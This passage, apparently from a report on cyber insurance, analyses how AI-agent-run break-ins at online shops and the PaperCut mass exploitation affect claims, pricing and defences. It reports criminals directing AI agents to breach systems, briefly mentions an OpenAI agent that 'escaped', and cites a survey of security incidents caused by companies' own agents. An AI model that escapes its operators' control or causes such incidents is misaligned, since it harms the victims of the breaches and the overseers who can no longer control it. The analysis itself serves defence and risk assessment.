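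Card network charges could cause another dispute. The shop normally owes them because it agreed to the card networks' rules in its contract with a payment company, and liability policies often exclude debts that the policyholder takes on by contract. A shop that accepts cards therefore needs a policy that specifically covers these charges.

The shop, or its insurer after paying the claim, could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor's contract may limit the amount to something like a year's fees. If the vendor hosts many shops, its own insurer also has to decide how many claims there are. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that when one incident causes large-scale losses, an insurer could treat them as a single claim, with one limit and one deductible, or as many separate claims.

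Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 shops each claim $200,000 from the vendor, or $8 million in all. The vendor's policy has a total limit of $5 million and a $100,000 retention per claim. If the shops' losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $5 million and the vendor pays the remaining $3 million. If they count as 40 claims, the vendor pays the first $100,000 of each, so the vendor and the insurer each pay $4 million. Counting them as one claim seems reasonable if the agents broke into a single server and reached every shop from there. It is harder to justify if the agents attacked each shop separately, even if one criminal was behind all the attacks.

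Many cyber policies also limit coverage to incidents that the customer discovers during the policy year, so if the shop renewed on January 1, its claim in March would fall under the new policy. If the insurer added an AI limit at that renewal, the limit might apply even though the break-in happened earlier. If NorForge or Reuters had warned the shop in October, the insurer could argue that the shop already knew about the incident when it renewed. A shop that receives such a warning should tell its insurer at once, even if it has found no damage.

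The insurer might also ask whether a government was behind the attack. In 2022 Lloyd's told insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, at a minimum those that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security. Stealing card numbers from one shop falls far short of that, even if a government ordered it. But some insurers use broader clauses that exclude any attack by or on behalf of a state, and under those the claim could depend on who the attacker was.

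The insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applied, and instructions in Chinese would not be enough. Fagerland saw no obvious state involvement, but other attackers may have used Cairn to spy for Chinese interests. Investigators often identify attackers partly by their tools, but this works less well when spies and thieves download the same free program and run it on the same commercial models. The stolen card numbers would be the shop's best evidence of an ordinary theft, although some hackers who work for governments also steal for themselves.

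## From a $50 break-in to an insured loss

Even a policy that clearly covers a break-in pays nothing unless the break-in costs the customer money. The best-known figure from the October campaign, $50 per successful attack, is an estimate of what the hacker spent. A victim's loss could range from nothing to millions of dollars.

### What the $50 leaves out

The figure of $50 per break-in comes from NorForge's estimates of $5 per attempt and a 10% success rate. Dividing the $5,000 token bill by roughly 1,200 attempts gives about $4 per attempt, which at a success rate of about 8% also works out to about $50. Using $5 per attempt with the 8% rate gives about $60. All three figures depend on the same estimate of token use, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate.

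Besides tokens, the hacker needed servers and time to prepare the target list and the software that passed it to the agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preparation took 100 hours, which the hacker valued at $30 an hour, and that the servers cost $1,000. The campaign would then have cost $9,000, or $90 per break-in. A second campaign would be cheaper because the hacker could reuse the software and much of the list.

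Turning access into money might cost more than getting in. In the September card thefts, the operator steered that stage personally. If that work took five hours per shop at the same $30 an hour, it would add $150 for each shop the hacker exploited, three times the token cost of the break-in. The hacker could sell the access instead, but a buyer who still had to do this work would presumably pay less for it.

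Gambit estimated that the September thefts cost about $25 per company to carry out. Even if that was the cost of each attempt and only a quarter of attempts succeeded, each successful break-in would have cost about $100. The estimate did not depend on NorForge's panels, so it gives some independent support for a cost in the tens of dollars rather than the thousands.

Falling AI prices would reduce the $50 cost, though not necessarily in proportion to the price of a token. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026), a technology company's article about corporate spending on AI, reports that one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023. A comparable model now costs a fraction of that, but companies' AI bills still rose because an agent uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply. The article also cites the research firm Gartner, which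 recommends comparing models by their cost per successful task. That cost also depends on how many tokens a task needs and how often the model succeeds.

The $50 figure is a cost per successful task, which equals the tokens used per attempt times the price per token, divided by the success rate. Halving the token price or doubling the success rate would cut it to $25. Coordinating the agents better could also lower it. In a controlled experiment that Nexithon Technologies describes, researchers kept the same models but changed the software that organised their work, and the cost per task fell by 41%. An improved version of Cairn might make attacks cheaper even if AI companies never cut their prices.

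A hacker could also spend the savings on longer attacks. Suppose token prices halve, the hacker uses twice as many tokens on each shop, and the success rate rises from 8% to 12%. The bill is still about $5,000, but the agents break into 144 companies instead of 100. Insurers have more reason to worry about those 44 extra victims than about a hacker saving $2,500. With the invented costs above, free tokens would only reduce the cost of a break-in from $90 to $40. The hacker's time and the difficulty of selling stolen cards probably limit this kind of crime more than the price of AI.

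### The steps before a claim

A shop can't claim for a break-in it doesn't know about. A hidden way into a website doesn't lock files or stop orders, so the owner may learn of it only when banks trace card fraud back to the shop or an outsider sends a warning. A warning can lead to a claim straight away, because the shop has to investigate, but it may also prevent a much larger claim.

The break-in then has to cause a loss, such as an investigator's bill, stolen customer data or lost sales. Because the panels in October were open, a shop could suffer a theft by somebody else even if the original hacker never came back. NorForge's researchers identified hundreds of passwords, access keys and other secrets on the panels, and an automated tool classified 11% of these secrets as valid, according to Radar Digital. Anyone who came across a panel could have copied them.

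Finally, the shop needs a policy in force, and the loss has to exceed its retention. Large companies often accept retentions of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more in return for a lower premium. If SharkNinja has a policy like that, cleaning up a product support site could easily cost less than the retention, and its insurer would pay nothing. For a small shop with a $10,000 retention, the investigators' bill alone could exceed it.

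Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents break into 100 shops. Fifty owners discover the intrusion within a year, and 20 of them lose more than $10,000. If a quarter of those 20 have cyber insurance, insurers receive five claims. The real proportions could be very different, particularly if the hacker starts stealing card details, because banks would then notice many break-ins that the owners had missed.

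### Claim frequency and severity

Cyber claims from large American companies have become less frequent but larger, which doesn't fit the idea that attacks are simply becoming more common. Chubb's figures, which Triple-I included in the brief that Claims Journal summarised, show that the average claim among large US businesses more than doubled to over $4.4 million in 2025, while claim frequency fell by 34%. Together, these changes raised the expected cost per company by about a third or more (0.66 times at least 2 is at least 1.32).

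A few enormous claims could account for much of the increase. Higher retentions could also raise the average, because when customers agree to bear more of each loss, small claims drop out of the count. Or better security may have prevented many ordinary break-ins but not the worst ones. We can't tell from the two figures which explanation is right, and both figures describe 2025, before any of the Cairn attacks.

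Intelligent Insurer's *SME cyber claims post their sharpest single-year jump in five years*, from August 2026, covers Chubb's figures for Europe and the UK, where claims became more expensive in 2025 and their frequency diverged sharply by company size. The article also reports a jump in claims from small and mid-sized firms, so it is plausible that these firms claimed more often while large ones did not.

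The FBI received more than 1 million reports of cyber incidents in the United States in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024. Reported losses grew from about $16 billion to nearly $21 billion, so the average loss per report rose from about $18,600 to somewhere below $21,000. These averages are far below Chubb's because the FBI also counts reports from individuals, and many of the losses come from scams that a company's cyber policy would never cover.

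Claims Journal also cites the FBI's figure of nearly $893 million for losses linked to AI, about 4% of the total. To report such a loss, victims have to recognise that AI was involved. That is easier with a faked voice on the telephone than with a break-in by agents, so the figure is probably a poor measure of attacks like those in October.

Warnings that AI agents could raise claim frequency are based mainly on what attacks cost criminals, because there were few claims to study. In July, Snape quoted William Altman, director of cyber threat intelligence at CyberCube, who said that ransomware used to require a team and that paying that team limited how many attacks were worth running. Altman predicted that small businesses would become viable targets while discussing JADEPUFFER, not the OpenAI agent that escaped that month. In JADEPUFFER, a campaign documented by the security company Sysdig,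 a person chose the target and an AI agent then handled the intrusion and the extortion.

Invented numbers make his reasoning clearer. If a team costs $20,000 per attack and succeeds one time in ten, the gang has to make more than $200,000 from each success to profit. If an attempt costs $5 in tokens and the odds are the same, it only has to make more than $50. A shop from which a thief could take $2,000, too little to justify using the team, is then worth attacking, as long as collecting the money doesn't take too much work.

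Altman called this "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses." He also thought insurers should re-evaluate models that assume attackers have to be selective. CyberCube sells models to insurers, so it has an interest in persuading them that their old ones are out of date.

There is no evidence yet of the predicted claims. If they come, insurers should see more claims from small firms and a lower average claim, the reverse of what Chubb found among large American companies. An insurer that watched only its average claim might then think conditions were improving while its total losses rose.

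### An invented portfolio

Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies to small businesses. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 2% of the customers file a claim, and the average claim costs $100,000, so the insurer pays 200 claims and $20 million. For a loss ratio of 60%, it needs about $33.3 million in premiums, or $3,333 per policy.

AI-run break-ins then add 100 claims a year, at $40,000 each. These claims cost less than the existing ones because, unlike ransomware, the break-ins don't usually stop the business from operating. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to Claims Journal. Meanwhile, competitors force the insurer to cut its rates by 5%.

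| Situation | Claims | Cost of claims | Premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | $20.0 million | $33.3 million | 60% |
| Rate cut only | 200 | $20.0 million | $31.7 million | 63% |
| Extra claims only | 300 | $24.0 million | $33.3 million | 72% |
| Both | 300 | $24.0 million | $31.7 million | 76% |

Claim frequency has risen from 2% to 3%, while the average claim has fallen to $80,000. If expenses are another 35% of premiums, the insurer has gone from a 5% profit to an 11% loss. To return to a loss ratio of 60%, it would have to charge $4,000 per policy, about 26% more than it charges after the rate cut.

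If one in five break-ins at insured shops leads to a claim, as in the earlier example, the insurer's customers would have to suffer 500 break-ins to produce those 100 claims. At NorForge's estimated success rate of 10%, that means 5,000 attempts, or one for every two customers. The tokens would cost about $25,000. The hackers' total cost would be higher, because they don't choose targets by insurer and would also attack many other shops. The October campaign was much too small to have this effect, since its hundred or so victims were spread over four countries, and presumably over many insurers.

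The insurer could also raise its retentions so that shops paid another $10,000 of each loss. If all 300 claims were large enough for the full amount to apply, this would shift $3 million in losses from the insurer to the shops and lower the insurer's loss ratio to 66%.

### Who pays when few small firms have insurance

Many losses would never reach an insurer, because most small firms don't have a cyber policy. Estimates of the share that do range from 8% to 50%. At a panel discussion in New York, Helga Munger of Munich Re gave a figure for the UK and Europe, and John Keebler of CFC gave one for the United States (Hinton, 2026, *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover*). The highest figure comes from a survey for the American insurer Travelers (Hinton, 2026, *Seventy Percent Now Buy Cyber*).

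| Estimate from | Businesses it describes | Share with cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Small businesses in the UK and Europe | 8–10% |
| Swiss Re | Small and mid-sized businesses | 10–20% |
| CFC | Small and mid-sized businesses in the US | 20–30% |
| Travelers | Small US businesses that took part in a survey of insurance decision-makers | 50% |
| Travelers | Large US businesses in the same survey | 82% |

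Travelers surveyed 1,202 people who make decisions about business insurance, a role that is unlikely to exist at a firm that buys none. If about half of all small American firms resembled those in the survey, and the rest had no cyber cover, the overall share with cover would be 25%, in the middle of Keebler's range. Swiss Re's estimate could then be an average over several countries. For example, if a third of the firms were American and 25% of those had cover, compared with 9% of the rest, the average would be about 14%.

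Definitions may explain some of the remaining differences. A shop owner whose general business policy includes a little cyber cover might report having cyber insurance in one survey, while another estimate counts only separate cyber policies. A "small business" can also mean one with five employees or one with a few hundred.

The sources also disagree about whether take-up is growing. In the Travelers survey, the share of small businesses with cyber cover rose from 43% to 50% in a year, but Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) describes take-up as static among all kinds of customer. Both could be right if firms that already buy insurance are adding cyber cover while other firms still buy no insurance. The Travelers figures could also be somewhat too high, because Travelers sells cyber insurance and its respondents reported their own purchases.

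Wood (2026), in *SME cyber insurance uptake stalls everywhere except the US*, likewise puts take-up among small firms near 10% in most markets and at about three times that in America. Wood (2026), in *US small businesses buy cyber at triple the global rate*, says the likely reason is that more insurers compete for American customers, not that owners there are better informed. About half of small businesses in Munich Re's survey said nobody had ever offered them cyber insurance, which supports this view. Keebler explained that many brokers earn most of their commission from other products and risk being sued if they describe a complicated policy badly.

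Some of the shops on the October hacker's list are probably larger than the typical small business in these estimates, judging by their traffic. If 10% to 50% of 100 victims had cyber insurance, 50 to 90 had none.

Who pays depends largely on how many of the shops have insurance. Suppose 100 break-ins each cause a loss of $50,000, or $5 million in all, and every policy has a $10,000 retention (these numbers are invented too). If 10% of the shops have insurance, insurers pay $400,000, which is 8% of the total. If 25% do, insurers pay $1 million, and if 50% do, they pay $2 million. The shops bear the rest, at least at first. If a shop can't pay, the loss passes to its suppliers and staff, or to the payment company that handles its card sales. Banks may also refund customers for fraud and recover only part of the money.

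Insurers could therefore report good results in a year when AI-run attacks did serious harm to small businesses, especially in Europe. Munger told the panel that insurers matter less to regulators than they think, because so few small firms are their customers.

In early November the Lloyd's Market Association was close to publishing a simpler model policy for small firms. According to Hinton, its compulsory core covers support during an incident, restoring systems, and extortion. Cover for lost income and for liability over stolen data is optional, so that firms with small budgets can leave it out. A shop that bought only the core would get help with a break-in like those in October, but would have no cover for claims by customers or card networks if the hacker later stole card numbers.

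### One flaw attacked everywhere

The extra claims in the portfolio example arrive one at a time, and any claims from the October break-ins probably would too. Cairn's agents share discoveries only within a project, so finding a fault in one shop's website didn't automatically help them break into the next. But a hacker who noticed a fault in widely used shop software could pass it to the agents attacking every other shop on the list. The break-ins would then share a cause, and many claims could arrive together.

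A month earlier, something similar happened to users of PaperCut, a program for managing an organisation's printers. GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attackers through its own network of sensors, reconstructed the attack almost minute by minute. PaperCut published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. On August 31 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to work out how to exploit two flaws in the software. Within four hours the attacker had broken into a real organisation's server in Australia.

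The main attack began the next day, when the attacker directed hundreds of AI agents that used a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex program. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. By comparison, the October hacker's agents took about three weeks to breach a little over 100 companies.

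The shared flaw explains most of the difference in speed. The PaperCut attacker did the difficult work once and could repeat it on every vulnerable server at very little extra cost. Cost per break-in is a less useful measure here because nearly all the expense comes before the first victim.

GreyNoise found that the attacker harvested login details from 280 of the 440 systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise attributes the delays at other victims to the attacker not following up, which suggests that human attention was a limit here too. The attacker could have returned to many of the others later, so the final number may have been higher than 12.

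Education accounted for 204 of the 440 systems, probably because schools and universities are typical PaperCut customers. Insurers often try to reduce risk by covering customers in many places, which works well for floods and fires. That would have helped much less here, because the attack reached 48 countries in about two days. An insurer that specialised in schools could have insured many of the victims, even if they were on different continents.

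Suppose that 300 customers of the invented insurer with 10,000 policies run a program with a flaw like PaperCut's, and that agents break into all 300 customers' systems in one weekend. If 3% of them, or nine customers, lose control of their whole network, as in the PaperCut attack, and each of those claims costs $500,000, the insurer pays $4.5 million. If investigating each of the other 291 break-ins costs the insurer $20,000, that adds about $5.8 million. The total of $10.3 million raises the year's loss ratio from 60% to 91%, compared with 72% for the 100 scattered claims.

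If the attacker instead followed up at all 300 and caused the same $500,000 loss at each, the claims would come to $150 million, or four and a half times the insurer's annual premiums. Both cases involve the same number of break-ins and differ only in what the attacker does afterwards. Criminals still seem to do more of the work themselves at that stage than at any other. If agents become as good at it as they are at getting in, the larger loss becomes much more likely.

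The average claim might also be higher in a mass attack than in a series of separate ones. If 300 customers call the insurer's hotline on the same weekend, some will have to wait for an investigator, and an intruder who is still inside the network can do more damage in the meantime. Other insurers' customers would be looking for the same investigators.

GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident response companies to notify the 395 organisations breached through PaperCut. It could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to other criminals. Past break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion, so the victims' insurers had to allow for anything from a few hundred investigation bills to many ransomware claims.

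## Whether defenders and underwriters can keep up

Website owners can't control what criminals pay for AI, but they can make break-ins harder and less damaging. The October campaign suggests that it helps to list every system that faces the internet, fix flaws quickly, watch the payment page for changes, and look for attackers during the hours they spend probing a site before breaking in. Security researchers mostly agree that this old advice still works, but they disagree about whether owners can follow it fast enough.

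### What the October break-ins suggest for owners

SharkNinja's support site and the vendor-run site that Cummins was investigating were peripheral to the business. Satter reports that in the attack that impressed Fagerland, the agents got in by searching digital records for related systems. Much of what they searched was presumably public, so an owner can search it too. The owner also has records that a hacker lacks, such as old invoices from web designers. Switching off a forgotten site is often better than repairing it, because the site then needs no more maintenance. If a vendor runs the site, the owner may only be able to ask who installs the updates and how soon the vendor would report a break-in.

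Much of the evidence for fixing flaws quickly comes from Unit 42's study of the separate Cairn campaign against 19 organisations. Zorz reports that the agents used familiar weaknesses, including default passwords, exposed cloud services and old, publicly known flaws. At one standards body, they got dozens of working logins by guessing passwords. Software updates wouldn't have prevented that, but stronger passwords and a second login step might have, although the agents in Gambit's ten-step chain got past one-time codes.

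A shop can also send its customers a card skimmer through another company's code, even if its own server is secure. In November, attackers added malicious code to scripts from Optimizely, whose software lets companies test and customise their web pages. *Absolutely Everything Is Getting Hacked* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the code could steal card details and reached the sites of around 178 organisations, including IKEA and American Eagle. *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes the attack to a flaw at Optimizely, which says it has fixed the problem. Report URI, the security company that found the code, could not tell how the attackers had got into so many customers' projects. The attack has no known link to the October hacker.

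Optimizely's customers could have compared the code that visitors' browsers received with a list of approved scripts and investigated any change, even though they could not have patched the vendor's systems. The card industry's security standard has required many online shops to make this comparison since March 2025. The method suits the threat from the October hacker because it can detect a skimmer no matter how the intruder got in. It would not detect a thief who copied the customer database without changing the payment page.

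Fagerland also warns legitimate security testers that putting real customers' tests on an unsecured panel is "highly problematic". Those results could give a criminal a list of a shop's weaknesses, so a shop that pays for a test should ask where the testers keep the results and who can log in.

### Noticing an attack in time

Successful intrusions in the October campaign typically took around 23 hours. If a shop's staff work eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, a 23-hour attack that starts between Monday and Thursday overlaps with at least seven working hours. An attack that starts on Friday evening can finish before they return on Monday.

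Other attacks left defenders less time. Sela found that gaining access in the September card thefts usually took less than a day, and often only a few hours. The operations that Unit 42 studied lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. Once the PaperCut attacker had a working method, the agents broke in within seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and stop them.

When agents probe a shop's website, its server records odd requests and failed logins. Ordinary scanners send some of these to every public website all day, so an attack is hard to pick out. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Security companies may be able to write rules that detect those traces, at least until criminals change their tools.

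Talos recommends that companies use their own AI agents to sort alerts, so that human analysts can focus on the most important ones. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products, but the advice makes sense if the number of alerts is about to grow. It is less helpful to a medium-sized shop, which may not have an analyst.

In the statements Satter quotes, no company mentions noticing the agents during those 23 hours. We also don't know whether any of the thousand or so unsuccessful attempts failed because somebody intervened. Early detection is a sensible idea, but this campaign provides almost no direct evidence that it works.

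### Whether known defences are fast enough

Unit 42 has supplied arguments for both sides. In August, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the team's view that attackers had gained the advantage and that organisations were unprepared for what was coming. Days later, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker who used AI agents to breach a company's network within hours. But the team was more reassuring in November, in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026). According to Zorz's summary, it concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity, so careful management of accounts, fewer exposed systems and patching still work.

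These views are compatible. Once an owner fixes a flaw, neither a person nor an agent can use it, but owners now have less time to fix it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's software has 20 serious new flaws a year and the shop takes 30 days to fix each one. If criminals need 60 days to start using a new flaw, the shop is never exposed. If they need five days, each flaw exposes the shop for 25 days. That adds up to 500 days a year, so on average the shop has more than one flaw that criminals can use at any time. Fixing each flaw in a week would cut the 500 days to 40.

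PaperCut's users had about as little time. The first break-in came four days after the company's advisory. If the fix was available with the advisory, anyone who installed it within three days was safe from this attack, but many organisations that update once a month would still have been exposed.

A software update can also reveal to criminals the flaw it repairs. Landymore quotes a warning from Google that attackers now use AI to scan updates, work out which flaw each one repairs, and build an attack for it without human involvement. The safest time to install an update may therefore be the day it comes out, even though the owner knows least then about whether it works.

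A shop that keeps the agents out once may not be able to do so again. Zorz reports that the espionage attackers ran most of their DeepSeek operations on a cheaper model, but appear to have switched to a stronger one for targets that had resisted attack. The October hacker presumably still has the list of more than 1,000 shops that the agents had not broken into, and could try them again with a better model.

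Defenders can use better models too. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser now at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. She said it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If both are right, defenders' backlog of unfixed flaws will grow.

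At NorForge's estimate of $5 per attempt, a shop could run agents against a copy of its own website every week for $260 a year. With access to the site's source code, the shop's agents would probably find more flaws than an outsider's could. The shop would then have to pay somebody to check the findings, fix the flaws and test that the checkout still worked, which would cost far more than the tokens.

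Security companies can also try to shut down attackers' servers, but attackers can replace them. Gambit notified the victims of the September card thefts and worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to block the thief's infrastructure. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) (roughly, "Hacker used AI agents to steal data on more than 600,000 bank cards"), Cloudflare said the thief kept creating new servers.

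### When a patch causes the outage

Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in its software in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. Reuters reported the count in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that tests clients' defences, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing. Other programs depend on the components being patched, so one faulty patch can stop many things from working.

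In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in the web language PHP, and governments and companies hurried to fix them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that such work had already caused some limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to "come back up" after the fixes and that this had happened at the National Security Agency.

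The agency said its network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance", which might have included the patching. The evidence linking the other outages that week to patching is weaker. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. So rushed patching can cause outages, but estimates of how many it caused that week rest mostly on expert opinion.

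A shop can install a patch at once or test it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing takes a week and that an untested patch has a 1% chance of closing the checkout for a day, which would cost $20,000. Installing it untested then has an expected cost of $200. If criminals are already using the flaw and have a 1% chance of breaking in during that week, with a loss of $100,000, waiting has an expected cost of $1,000, so the shop should patch immediately. If nobody is using the flaw and the chance of a break-in is only 0.05%, waiting has an expected cost of $50, so the shop should test first.

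Most flaws seem to belong in the second group. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, and that attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. He recommends deciding which ones need attention first. But a flaw is counted among the 1,363 only after someone has used it in an attack, and AI shortens the time before that happens. The count also leaves out weaknesses that never get a public entry, such as a guessable password or a mistake in a shop's own code, so the agents could still break into a shop that had installed every urgent patch.

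Insurers have reason to worry about bad patches as well as slow ones. If a policy covers accidental system failures, a patch that disables a site's checkout can lead to a claim. An insurer that told 10,000 customers to install the same untested patch on the same evening could cause the simultaneous claims it was trying to avoid.

### What underwriters ask for

Customers traditionally apply for cyber insurance by filling in a questionnaire once a year. One question might be whether the company installs critical updates within 30 days. A company that truthfully answers yes in October may have stopped by March, and whoever fills in the form may not know that an old support site exists.

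*Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that insurers increasingly want documented evidence that a customer's defences are improving. It describes CyQu Marketplace, a new service from the broker Aon. After a client completes a risk assessment, the service suggests which gaps to close first and connects the client with companies that can do the work. The client can show the results to underwriters. Brent Rieth, Aon's global cyber leader, said businesses have plenty of information about cyber risk but many struggle to act on it.

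Aon was promoting a product, so its account is better evidence of where brokers see demand than of how often underwriters reject clients who lack proof. Requiring proof also conflicts with the state of the market. Rosanes cites the underwriting firm DUAL, which calculated that international cyber rates had fallen 43% since late 2023 and warned that several markets could become unprofitable by 2027. When insurers are competing that hard, a customer who dislikes one insurer's paperwork can probably find another that requires less.

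Outside scanning requires less of the customer. The insurer starts from the company's web address, looks for related systems, identifies the software each one appears to run, and checks it against lists of known flaws. It can repeat the scan every week and warn the customer about a new problem in the middle of the policy year. A scan should find some of the weak points that a criminal's agents would.

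The insurer normally stops there, because it has no permission to attack a customer's website. Its scan would therefore probably miss a subtle weakness like the one in the control panel that impressed Fagerland, and it could miss a site that a vendor runs at an unrelated address. It also can't tell whether a criminal already has an employee's password. *Forget breaking in* (Watson, 2026), by a cyber underwriter at Westfield Specialty, argues that insurers must adapt because attackers increasingly exploit trusted identities and software instead of traditional vulnerabilities. Claims for social engineering (tricking people, often into making a payment) and fraud rose 233% in Aon's latest survey, which suggests the same gap.

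An insurer could go further and, with the customer's permission, have agents attempt a real break-in before it offers a price. The tokens might cost only a few dollars, but the agents could damage a live shop, as the card thief's agents did when their clean-up destroyed a victim's data. The customer would also have a record of every weakness it had failed to repair. If one of these weaknesses later led to a claim, the insurer might use the record to dispute it.

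### Confidence and AI agent incidents

A survey by RSA, which sells identity security products, gives underwriters a reason to distrust customers' self-ratings. A research company questioned 2,551 security and technology leaders for RSA between September 17 and October 17, just before the Reuters story. The survey covered AI agents that the respondents' own organisations run, which are a different risk from a criminal's agents. Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that 40.7% of respondents said an agent had led to a security incident, though the rates varied widely between groups.

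| How RSA grouped the organisations | Higher incident rate | Lower incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in finding every agent | Extremely confident: 49% | Least confident: 17% |
| Number of agents | More than 10,000: 65% | Fewer than 100: 19% |
| Time to cut off a compromised agent | More than a week: 70% | Under an hour: 22% |

RSA suggests that organisations may have improved their controls after an incident and now feel more confident, or that they are more confident than their controls justify. Some of the least confident organisations may also have had incidents they never discovered, because an organisation that can't find its agents is less likely to notice when one causes trouble.

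The number of agents each organisation runs could also explain part of the difference. If 65% of the extremely confident organisations ran more than 10,000 agents and the rest ran fewer than 100, their incident rate would be about 49% even if confidence made no difference. The real split is probably less extreme.

The survey can't show which explanation is right. RSA did not define "AI agent" or "security incident", and it asked whether an incident had ever happened. Its chief executive, Greg Nelson, told Hinton that some respondents might have counted a misused chatbot.

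An underwriter may not need to know the cause. If confident applicants have more claims, the insurer shouldn't give them a discount for confidence. But the survey measured past incidents, not future claims, and did not ask about insurance. It is better evidence for ignoring self-ratings than for charging confident companies extra.

Nelson thinks underwriters should ask for evidence instead. He would want a list of agents with a named human owner for each, logs of what every agent has done, and proof that its permissions are limited to its task. He would also want records of a named person approving high-impact actions, and a tested time for cutting off an agent's access, ideally under an hour. Only 21.4% of the organisations could cut off access that quickly, and all of them had at least 2,500 employees. RSA would benefit if insurers demanded some of this, but the approach is sound and also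 applies to websites. A shop could keep a list of its sites with a named owner for each, and record how long it takes to shut one down.

### How much security AI saves

Organisations that used security AI and automation had average breach costs of $4 million, about a third less than the $5.93 million average for those without them, according to IBM figures reported by Claims Journal. The difference seems to give insurers a strong reason to favour customers that use AI for defence, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. That is a larger problem than IBM's interest in the result as a seller of security products.

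A company that buys advanced security tools is also more likely to have tested backups, experienced staff and a plan for what to do after a break-in. Those differences could produce a gap nearly as large as IBM's even if security AI had no effect on the cost of a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach costs a well-run company $3.5 million and any other company $6.5 million, with or without the tools. If 80% of the companies with the tools are well run, but only 20% of those without them are, the average breach costs $4.1 million in the first group and $5.9 million in the second.

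The comparison could also understate the benefit. Large companies are probably more likely to use these tools, and their breaches tend to cost more because they hold more data. IBM's averages also leave out any breaches the tools prevented, and if many of those were small, the remaining breaches would have a higher average cost.

Insurers could run a better test by offering free monitoring to a randomly chosen half of their small customers, then comparing the two halves' claims over the next two years, including those of customers that never switched it on. At a claim rate of 2% a year, an insurer would need thousands of customers in each half to detect a moderate effect, and a large insurer has that many. Until somebody does this, a discount for security AI is partly a discount for being the kind of company that buys it. This may still be a reasonable way to set a price, but a badly run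 company that buys the tool shouldn't expect to save $1.93 million on a breach.

### Whether small firms can meet stricter demands

Small firms often have no security budget, as Claims Journal notes, and much of the available advice is not written for them. On October 30, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant published guidance against "machine-speed intrusions" in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Google estimates that it takes 35 minutes to read, but acting on such advice takes longer, and the person responsible for security at a small firm may also have other work.

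A discount may not cover the cost of the work either. The invented shop from earlier in the report has an expected loss of $2,000 and pays a premium of $3,200. Suppose a monitoring service costs $1,500 a year and cuts the expected loss by a quarter, or $500. The insurer could lower the premium by $800 and keep the same loss ratio, but the shop would still be $700 worse off, before counting uninsured losses. If the insurer could buy the service in bulk for $300 per customer, it would save $500 in claims on each one. Small shops may therefore get better security sooner if insurers provide it rather than demand proof of it.

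A shop can also move to a hosted platform, where another company runs the software and installs the updates. This is probably the most realistic way for many owners to get flaws fixed within days. But it makes more shops depend on the same company, so an insurer might get fewer separate claims but face a greater risk that one failure leads to many claims at once.

Some useful measures remain cheap. Claims Journal reports that 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 report declined to pay, partly because they had better backups and planning. A small shop can keep a copy of its website and orders somewhere an intruder can't reach, and practise restoring it. A backup helps the shop recover from ransomware, a destructive clean-up or a bad patch, but it doesn't protect against the theft of card numbers.

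Most small firms have no cyber policy. A firm that lost its policy would have to pay for its own investigators and lawyers after a break-in, and find them while the intruder might still be in its systems. It would also stop receiving warnings from the insurer's scans, and could lose business with larger customers whose contracts require cyber insurance. An insurer that doubts a firm's security can spare it some of these losses by offering a smaller policy, for instance with a higher retention and a limit of $250,000 instead of $1 million.

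Insurance rates are still falling in many countries, so a shop that one insurer rejects can probably find cover elsewhere. That was much harder after the ransomware surge, when many insurers refused applicants that lacked a second login step. If AI-run attacks cause similar losses, small firms could face demands for proof, higher prices and fewer willing insurers at once.
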